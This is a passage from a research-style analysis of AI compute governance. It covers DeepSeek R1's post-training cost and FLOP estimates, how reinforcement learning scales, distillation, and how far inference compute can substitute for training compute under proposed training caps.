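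R1's post-training took 147,000 chip-hours in total, about 5.5 percent of the 2.66 million used to pretrain V3. Its two main runs lasted less than 12 days combined, on a quarter as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. But that total was large for post-training, given that V3's own took only 5,000 chip-hours. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning for some models.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

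DeepSeek did not publish a FLOP total for R1, but V3's pretraining gives a rough way to convert R1's chip-hours to FLOP. The earlier calculation put that pretraining at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches 2.9 × 10²⁴ with general formulas for models of this kind. Dividing 3 × 10²⁴ by V3's 2.66 million pretraining chip-hours gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour. At that rate, R1-Zero took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the final R1 run about 5 × 10²², and all the chip-hours reported for R1 about 1.7 × 10²³.

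This conversion assumes that a chip does as much arithmetic in an hour of reinforcement learning as in an hour of pretraining. DeepSeek's published settings suggest that it does far less. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. With Epoch AI's figures for the length of an attempt and the FLOP per token, that comes to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, around an eighteenth of the figure from chip-hours. Later attempts were longer, but doubling the average length would bring the total to only 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

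Waiting may explain much of the difference. DeepSeek generated attempts in rounds of 8,192, so the 198 hours contained about 650 rounds of 18 minutes each. If training on a round could begin only after its longest attempt finished, many chips would have been largely idle while the last attempts ran. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, which would take 11 minutes at 50 tokens a second, the speed Epoch AI measured when DeepSeek served R1 to customers. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length for the last 2,200 steps. The chips also had to load and unload models between generating, scoring and training.

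On these figures, each chip averaged about 58 tokens a second. An H800 serving DeepSeek's models to customers can generate about 1,850, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

R1-Zero therefore took around 10²² FLOP counting the arithmetic its chips performed, or around 10²³ counting the time they were occupied. An inspector monitoring the chips would get the larger number, but a developer could honestly report the smaller one. The difference matters for rules such as the MIRI draft, which limits post-training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP.

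Epoch AI's estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, made in January 2025, was higher than either. The first version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper did not give the number of attempts per step, so Epoch AI had to guess it, and its guess was 128 times too high. Its cost estimate of about $1 million was only about five times too high for R1-Zero, because it also assumed that the chips would work as efficiently as in pretraining, which partly offset the first error.

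Before reasoning models, the usual reference for gains from post-training was *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues. It covered methods such as letting a model use tools, writing better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning the increase in training compute that would improve the model by the same amount. Most of the methods had a gain of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training.

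R1 took several times that share, measured in chip time. The survey's figures also come from different methods, so they are useful as history but are weak evidence of what long reinforcement learning can add. DeepSeek did not estimate a compute-equivalent gain for R1. That would require a series of larger models without the reinforcement learning, to see how much more pretraining it takes to reach the same scores.

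### What the price leaves out

The $294,000 covers only the last successful runs, and a developer starting from nothing would pay much more. The largest cost it leaves out is the base model, V3. DeepSeek put V3's full training at $5.6 million, using the same rental price, and noted that this excluded earlier research and test runs. Outside estimates range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder. Because DeepSeek published V3's weights, other developers can now download the base model instead of paying to train one.

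The cost also excludes experiments before the main runs. DeepSeek prepared with a 30-billion-weight model on a different type of chip, the Nvidia A100, and tried smaller models that did not improve. It tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning instead of final answers, but found it hard to define a step or tell whether one was right. It also tried the kind of search that AlphaGo used, but found too many possible continuations of a text to search well. A developer who has read the paper can skip these failures, so its costs should be lower than DeepSeek's.

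Renting is also cheaper than buying. At Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 512 similar chips would cost around $16 million. A developer that already has chips for other purposes would not need to buy them, and a state preparing a secret programme might not be able to rent them.

The dollar total does not include salaries either. The paper lists 18 core contributors and many others, and human annotators checked and rewrote some of the data. DeepSeek also had to assemble tens of thousands of problems with reliable answers. For more than 7,000 programming problems whose original tests were not public, it had another of its models write new tests, then checked them against solutions known to be right or wrong.

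R1 may also have benefited from other companies' models. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them on purpose. (Whether Chinese companies have deliberately trained on American models' outputs is a separate dispute.) If those pages contained good examples of reasoning, R1-Zero did not discover everything by itself, and the cost figure leaves out part of what made the training work.

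DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not have contained o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, it solved 22.3 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary chat version. On the 2025 problems, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 percent.

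The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach reasoning without examples from o1. But the result is far below R1-Zero's 77.9 percent, and the model was much smaller than V3, so the experiment cannot show how much V3 gained from other models' answers. It also qualifies DeepSeek's account of its early failures with small models, because a 7-billion-weight model could improve, at least if its developers had already specialised it in mathematics.

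### Smaller models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models by distillation. It took public models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, and fine-tuned each on the examples for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. The last row of the table shows the results for a Qwen base model of 32 billion weights that DeepSeek instead trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

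| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

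The smallest distilled model did better than the best closed models only on the mathematics tests, although the supplement describes it as better without that qualification. It was worse than GPT-4o at science and programming. The larger distilled models did better than GPT-4o in all three subjects, and the one with 32 billion weights came within eight points of R1 on AIME.

Distillation also worked much better than reinforcement learning at this size. The distilled 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored more than 25 points higher on AIME than the one trained with reinforcement learning, and it took less compute to train. Three passes through the distillation examples would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3.

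This saving depends on having a stronger model to copy. DeepSeek could make the 800,000 examples only because it had already trained R1-Zero and the early versions of R1. A developer who starts today can skip much of that work, since DeepSeek has published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and all six distilled models. But DeepSeek's researchers think that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

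## Whether gains from reinforcement learning stay cheap at the frontier

DeepSeek spent about 5.5 percent as many chip-hours on R1's post-training as on pretraining its base model. If reinforcement learning always took so little compute, a developer could keep improving a model just under a training cap without reaching the cap. Evidence since R1 suggests that each further gain of the same size takes about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, and that R1 was still at an early stage, where gains took little compute.

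### What developers have disclosed since R1

OpenAI gave the best-known hint in April 2025, when it launched o3, four months after its predecessor, o1. It plotted the two models' scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the axis almost certainly shows reinforcement learning compute alone. The earliest version on the chart scores about 25 percent with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be unlikely if that figure covered all of its training.

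xAI went further with Grok 4 in July 2025. Its launch video included a chart on which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining, as Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads it. Neither company gave absolute numbers. Nvidia and Microsoft published enough about two other reasoning models for Epoch AI to estimate theirs.

| Model | Reinforcement learning compute | Share of pretraining | Basis |
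|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | under 1% | Hours from Nvidia; the rest estimated by Epoch AI |
| R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | 101,000 H800-hours, or 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | about 4% of chip-hours | Hours from DeepSeek; FLOP estimated |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 10 times o1's | perhaps 10% | Multiple from OpenAI; share is an illustration by Ord |
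| Grok 4 (xAI) | not disclosed | about 100% | xAI's chart, as read by Ord |

The shares rise from almost nothing to parity, but the rows are not equally informative. Microsoft and Nvidia fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by o3-mini and R1 before reinforcement learning began, so part of the result came from other companies' models. Epoch AI's conversion for Nvidia assumes that the chips ran at 30 percent of their rated speed. DeepSeek's chips seem to have run at a much lower percentage during reinforcement learning, so the Nvidia figure may be too high. The table leaves out Epoch AI's early estimate for R1, which was much too high.

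### Why both "cheap" and "expensive" are true

Ord measured the slopes of OpenAI's published curves. On the o1 launch chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 percent. On the o3 chart, a 10,000-fold increase raised it from about 26 to 88 percent. Both slopes are roughly 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

A curve like this is steep when spending is low. In a January 2025 passage quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains". If the curve kept its shape, going from $100 million to $1 billion would bring the same improvement, but the added spending would be a thousand times larger.

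This is hard to see in the training total at first, because pretraining starts out so much larger than reinforcement learning. The table follows an example of Ord's, setting pretraining at 1 and raising reinforcement learning tenfold in each row.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Rise in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
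| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A developer moving from the first row to the second does ten times as much reinforcement learning with 9 percent more total compute. If xAI's chart is right, Grok 4 was already in the third row, where the next tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by more than five. A country that starts with a downloaded base model and no reinforcement learning is still in the rows where scaling up takes relatively little compute, regardless of how much the leading companies use.

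Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had already increased reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training compute. GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining than GPT-3, and he estimated that a jump of the same size through reinforcement learning alone would take a million times more reinforcement learning. For a model like Grok 4, this would mean replacing each of 200,000 chips with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning from increases that add little to total training compute, and then no more.

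That calculation multiplies two rough exchange rates and assumes that methods do not change, so the million is only an indication. The slopes also come only from AIME, whose answers a program can check, which favours reinforcement learning. Ord knows of no OpenAI training curves for other benchmarks. He finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on two other benchmarks, which would fit GPT-5 having had ten times more reinforcement learning. But OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, so this is weak evidence that the slopes hold beyond AIME.

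Models tend to write longer attempts as reinforcement learning proceeds, which may account for part of the poor slope. If attempt length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 10,000 times more compute allows only 100 times more steps. A developer could limit the length, but the model would lose some ability.

Epoch AI considered how long reinforcement learning could grow faster than training as a whole. Total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year, and the largest runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI expected that if reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up by 2026 and then slow to the general rate. This projection used the early estimate for R1 as its starting point. Starting from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP instead, the gap is three or four orders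 of magnitude and would take about nine to twenty months to close at that pace, although xAI seems to have closed it within months. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, whereas OpenAI achieved one in four months.

### Whether the curve flattens

Ord drew straight lines through parts of curves that must bend eventually, since no score can pass 100 percent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to find the bend. Working mostly at Meta, they used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, largely to train a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. They then fitted this curve to the results:

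R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far and R is the share of attempts that succeed. R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Suppose B is 2, about what Khatri and colleagues measured for their best recipe in one comparison. The model then has 20 percent of the possible gain at half of C_mid, 50 percent at C_mid, 80 percent at twice C_mid and 99 percent at ten times C_mid, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

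Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The whole run used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, but on newer chips and with a far smaller model.

The ceiling depends on the recipe as well as the compute. Khatri and colleagues estimated different ceilings for the methods published by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax and the French company Mistral. The highest estimate, 61 percent, was for ScaleRL, their own combination of methods. Storing the numbers in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling of an early version of their recipe from 52 to 61 percent, the kind of gain that a cap on compute would not stop.

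Newer work has not settled whether the bend comes soon enough to matter. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model for 200 steps and found that the curve above and a straight line against the logarithm of compute gave almost indistinguishable fits. When they extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

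Large developers have reported only the log-linear part of the curve, where performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Meta said in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model improved log-linearly on its training problems during reinforcement learning, with smooth gains on problems it had not seen. Microsoft AI (2026) described its reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 as built for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps, without distillation. Both are company accounts of runs that went well, and Meta's chart measures compute in steps, which outsiders cannot convert to FLOP.

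### What the base model does to the price

Reinforcement learning takes less compute when the base model is better. Khatri and colleagues repeated their training on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout, which outperformed the 8-billion-weight model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this relationship in chess, where small models can learn to play and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on worked examples, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right. After 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they proposed this rule:

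score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the model's prediction error after pretraining, C is the reinforcement learning compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. Lower pretraining error very closely predicted a higher score, and more pretraining text predicted a larger g. A weakly pretrained model therefore started lower and improved more slowly.

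Shen and colleagues used the rule to find the best way to split a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The share that should go to reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million weights to 28 percent for one with 680 million. The largest budget they considered was 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of a frontier run. They also checked a 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematics and found the same pattern in how pretraining affected reinforcement learning, but they did not test the best split for that model.

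Ord's estimates imply a similar share. He estimates that a GPT-sized jump takes two tenfold increases in pretraining compute or six in reinforcement learning compute, so one tenfold increase in pretraining gives the same gain as three in reinforcement learning. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would then do best by using a quarter of it for reinforcement learning, because at that split a little extra compute helps equally in either stage. The agreement may be partly luck, since one figure comes from tiny chess models and the other from a company's launch charts. Still, both suggest that a frontier developer should use a far larger share of its compute for reinforcement learning than the 4 or 5 percent that DeepSeek did.

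The same ratio limits what a developer could gain from reinforcement learning under a cap that covers only pretraining. The developer could still get the early gains, which take little compute and were large for R1. After that, it would have to increase reinforcement-learning compute a hundredfold to match a fivefold increase in pretraining compute.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways of solving problems or makes it more likely to use ways it already has. If it only does the second, the base model limits how much training can improve performance, as Ruiloba Portilla's argument assumes. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about an eighth of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared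 in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model might also have used those strategies if it had been given more attempts.

On mathematics tests, the trained models usually did better than the base model on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when each model had 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model trained on mathematics did better by both measures. Shen and colleagues found similarly mixed results in chess. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. In both studies, the base model strongly influenced the results but did not set a fixed limit.

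### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model it had released earlier that year. This is a problem for ranking models by training FLOP, because a threshold set between the two would have caught only GPT-4.5. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, also from Epoch AI, describes a similar case in which o1 far outperformed GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, through a new training method rather than much more training compute.

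The steep early part of the curve can produce such a reversal. While reinforcement learning used little compute relative to pretraining, OpenAI could increase it tenfold with much less compute than a larger base model would have needed. It could not do this again once reinforcement learning had become a large part of the total, so the comparison is evidence only about that early period.

Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 can reason at length before answering, so some of its advantage comes from inference compute used for each answer. Ord found that most of the gain from turning a base model into a reasoning model came from much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in his example.

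A fair test would give GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning as GPT-5, but OpenAI has not published one. Shen's and Khatri's results suggest that the larger base model would perform better. OpenAI has not disclosed training compute for either model, so Epoch AI's ranking is an estimate.

### Tasks may run short before chips do

More chips help only if the model has suitable problems to practise on. With DeepSeek's method, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. As a model improves, it can no longer learn from the easy problems, and it still can't solve most of the very hard ones.

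In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, some problems became too easy to be useful. They spent added compute on more passes over the same problems, and the model did better when they permanently dropped any problem it already solved at least 90 percent of the time. Their ceiling applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so it may partly reflect a shortage of problems. Reusing problems does work for a while. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites mathematics experiments in which up to about 25 passes over the same data worked nearly as well as using fresh problems.

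Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, studied problems that a base model almost never solved in 512 attempts. They kept sampling until the model found a correct solution, then gave it the opening of that solution and trained it to finish the rest. The model reached the same training score with half the compute of the best alternative they tried, even counting the compute spent finding the solutions. It also got better at solving the same problems without being given the opening. Compute can also be used to make more attempts at each problem, but *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts rises with the budget only up to a point.

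Developers also need many kinds of problems. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics reliably improved mathematics scores, while scores in other areas rose or fell depending on the model and the test. Mathematics problems are easy to collect and mark. For longer work, such as operating software or doing research, someone has to build a training environment, which is a simulated workplace with tools, a goal and a way of scoring the result. Scoring can also be the slowest part of training, as it was for DeepSeek with software bugs, and faster chips for the model would not have solved that.

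In *The future of Meta Superintelligence*, SemiAnalysis estimates that Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which sell human-made training data and environments, each have annual revenue above $1 billion, and that several companies barely a year old have around $100 million. SemiAnalysis thinks good data will not run out if developers want it enough. That may be right, but the cost of tasks would then grow along with compute, and a count of FLOP does not include it. Epoch AI also points to the cost of running many parallel experiments to find which problems and scoring methods work.

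### Compute by stage

A recent model from Thomson Reuters shows how much the price depends on which costs are included. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how they took Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that Alibaba had already trained to reason, and trained it further for legal, tax and news work. They estimate that the final run cost under $450,000 over three weeks. They never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips, so the run took at most about 185,000 chip-hours. They estimate that the whole project cost about $40 million, roughly 90 times as much, with most of the money going to research, experiments and software that they can use again.

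On their own set of tests, the average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5 percent, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The largest gains were in political neutrality, in handling long texts and on a test of AI agents doing legal work. Scores fell from 76.2 to 73.7 in factual accuracy, from 94.9 to 94.0 in mathematics and from 43.9 to 39.9 in coding. The project shows that a small team can cheaply improve a finished reasoning model in fields its makers had neglected. It is much weaker evidence that anyone can cheaply improve the best models where companies have already spent heavily on reinforcement learning.

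Settling that would require a frontier developer to publish the FLOP and chip-hours of each stage separately, with scores at several points during reinforcement learning and the number of distinct problems used. Results from applying the same reinforcement learning to a smaller and a larger base model would also help. A cap on all training would restrict the leading companies' next gains if they now spend a quarter or more of their training compute on reinforcement learning, but would barely affect those gains if they still spend a few percent.

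## How far inference compute can replace training compute

Even a cap that counts reinforcement learning leaves out inference compute, the compute used to run the finished model. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷, which assumes that inference compute can replace training compute over a very wide range. Researchers have measured this substitution over a much narrower range, and it depends heavily on the task.

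### Ways to spend more compute on a question

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Each step can build on the earlier ones, so the model can find a mistake and go back. This suits problems with many dependent steps, such as a long calculation. It helps little with questions about obscure facts the model never learned.

Users can also run many attempts at the same question and keep one answer. If nobody can check the answers, they usually take the most common one. If a question has two plausible answers and a model picks the right one 60 percent of the time, taking the majority of five attempts raises its success rate to 68 percent. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same vote lowers its success rate to 32 percent, because voting favors the answer the model already gives more often.

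Repeated attempts help more when a checker can recognise a correct answer, because only one attempt has to be right. If each attempt has a 40 percent chance, at least one of five will be right 92 percent of the time. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in about 700. Programs with tests, formal proofs and break-ins to a computer system are all easy to check in this way. For an essay or medical advice, the user has to trust a person or another model to pick the best answer, and mistakes in picking limit the gain. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that developers neglected these methods historically because, for many early uses of language models, producing a correct answer was not much harder than checking one.

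The third way is to run the model as an agent, which works in a loop with tools such as a command line and chooses each action based on the results so far. Long jobs soon produce more text than the model can read at once, so the software replaces the older part with a summary. One agent can also hand parts of a job to others. This suits work whose parts don't depend much on each other, but there is less evidence that it helps. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) let their agent delegate to helpers, although delegation had not improved results in an earlier test on other mathematical conjectures.

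*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared several of these methods under the same conditions. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than testers usually allow, and let each model submit any number of answers.

| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in this study | Average gain, in points |
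|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench showed almost no gain even with over 600 times as many tokens. The two software tests showed little gain, partly because their usual limits are already high. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

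In half of the runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each submitted answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Real questions don't come with an answer key, so the 25-point gain applies only where answers can be checked some other way. The 9-point gain is also inflated, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was right. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

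How the tokens were divided also mattered. Several short, independent attempts worked best for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers a question, and worst for tasks where the model acts on a computer and each step changes what it can do next.

### An early estimate of the exchange rate

Most later writers use the estimate in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). The paper predates reasoning models and draws on programming contests, mathematics and the board game Hex, among other things. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the trade-off to differ by type of task.

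| Type of task | Extra inference | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those needing particular facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Much of the last row comes from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote large numbers of programs for each contest problem. Writing more programs always helped when every program counted as a try. But when the system could submit only ten, it had to filter them first, and its results levelled off because the filter didn't always keep the best. Under that limit, a developer could cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using about 28 times more inference compute, and inference beyond that didn't help.

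Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the last row. To reach a million-fold increase, they extended their curve over twice the range of the data, and on an easier set of mathematics problems the gains stopped even with unlimited tries. They expected few valuable tasks to be this easy to check, but considered hacking and chip design important exceptions.

### Ruiloba Portilla's measurements

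Ruiloba Portilla repeated the exercise in August 2026 with newer models. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, and the training compute figures came mostly from Epoch AI's estimates. For each of four tests, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used, with the same ratio between the top and bottom of each band, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. As token use increased, the averages rose quickly, then flattened, and in places fell.

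The next step was to split the same runs by training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens across the whole test to score 70 percent, while those trained with around 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla's 25-fold rate, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, comes from these two counts, but their ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either number fits the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for ordinary language tasks, but the smaller one makes inference a better substitute for training.

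The width of the bands matters more than this slip. When the edges of two bands are a factor of 10 apart, the models in them can differ in training compute by anything from 3 to 30 times. Saving a factor of 10 in training would take about 200 times more inference if the real difference was near 3, and about 6 times more if it was near 30.

Ruiloba Portilla also put the runs on a grid of training compute against tokens and looked for cells with the same score, which form rough L-shapes. Around the bend, a model with less training can match another by using more tokens. On a test of reasoning over long documents, for example, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed ten times as many tokens to reach the same score as those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Along the arms, the exchange stops working, because a model with too little training doesn't reach the score however many tokens it uses, and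 extra training eventually stops reducing the tokens needed.

The clearest comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model and about 4.9 × 10²⁴ for the larger, nine times as much. The two fall on either side of the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft. The larger model scored higher at every token count. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more.

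That is good evidence that a ninefold difference in training still affects performance after some extra reasoning. The comparison covers only low and high reasoning effort, so it can't show where either model stops improving. The smaller model also uses less compute per token, because it uses 3.6 billion weights at a time instead of 5.1 billion, so counting tokens slightly understates its performance per FLOP.

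Each token band in the larger dataset contains different models, so a flat line doesn't prove that any single model has stopped improving. Some of the runs with the most tokens may come from models that waste them. The dataset also leaves out repeated sampling, which is a serious gap because Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings with that method.

### Can a 10²⁴ FLOP model perform like a 10²⁷ one?

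By the rule of thumb in Ord's essay for Forethought, 10,000 times more inference makes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP equivalent to one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶. At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate, those four orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to about 2.9 orders of magnitude of training (4 ÷ 1.4). Based on the token counts, the figure is about 3.5 (4 ÷ 1.16).

| Rate | Inference needed to save a factor of 10 in training | 10²⁴ FLOP model with 10,000 times more inference |
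|---|---|---|
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14 times | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, ordinary tasks | 10 to 100 times | 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ |

Ord's figure of 10²⁷ is therefore reasonable as arithmetic, and the corrected rate supports it better than the published one. But using one rate over the whole range is doubtful, because Ruiloba Portilla measured it over a 14-fold increase in tokens and Ord's example applies it to a 10,000-fold increase.

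Villalobos and Atkinson expected most single techniques to save about one order of magnitude of training compute, and combinations to save two or three. They expected larger savings only on tasks whose answers are easy to check. By these estimates, one technique would let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with about 10²⁵, and a combination would let it match one trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. Ord's example is therefore at the top of their range for ordinary tasks. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also describes the tradeoff as limited, often to a few orders of magnitude.

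In more recent data from Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of McFadyen and colleagues' six models stopped improving somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so within an 80-fold increase. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP behaved the same way, an 80-fold increase in tokens would let it match a model trained with between 2 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at Ruiloba Portilla's two rates, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

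The size of the increase depends on the starting point, though. An answer of 64,000 tokens already contains a lot of reasoning. GPT-4o used about 700 tokens on competition problems, and going from there to 5 million is a 7,000-fold increase, not far short of Ord's 10,000. Reasoning models have already made part of the gain in his example, so a user who starts from one of them has less left to gain on ordinary questions.

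None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give a model trained just under a cap 10,000 times the usual tokens on long tasks and compare it with models trained far above the cap. Until someone runs that test, 10²⁵ is a better-supported estimate than 10²⁷ for tasks whose answers can't be checked easily, and the upper limit for easily checked tasks is unknown.

### Large budgets in hacking and mathematics

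Large inference budgets also helped most in 2026 on tasks whose results are easy to check. In March, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on hacking problems with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds of action. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount, and that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Models released in November 2025 made more use of the extra tokens than earlier ones.

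An attempt that used the full 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the rate for a model of R1's size, 50 million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, even if the model generated every token anew. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the training limit in the MIRI draft.

AISI also measures the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increases this length from about 2 hours to 14 for the best current models. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI estimates that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. AISI also found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. A low token limit therefore cuts off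 the longest tasks first, and these are the tasks that would matter most for a treaty.

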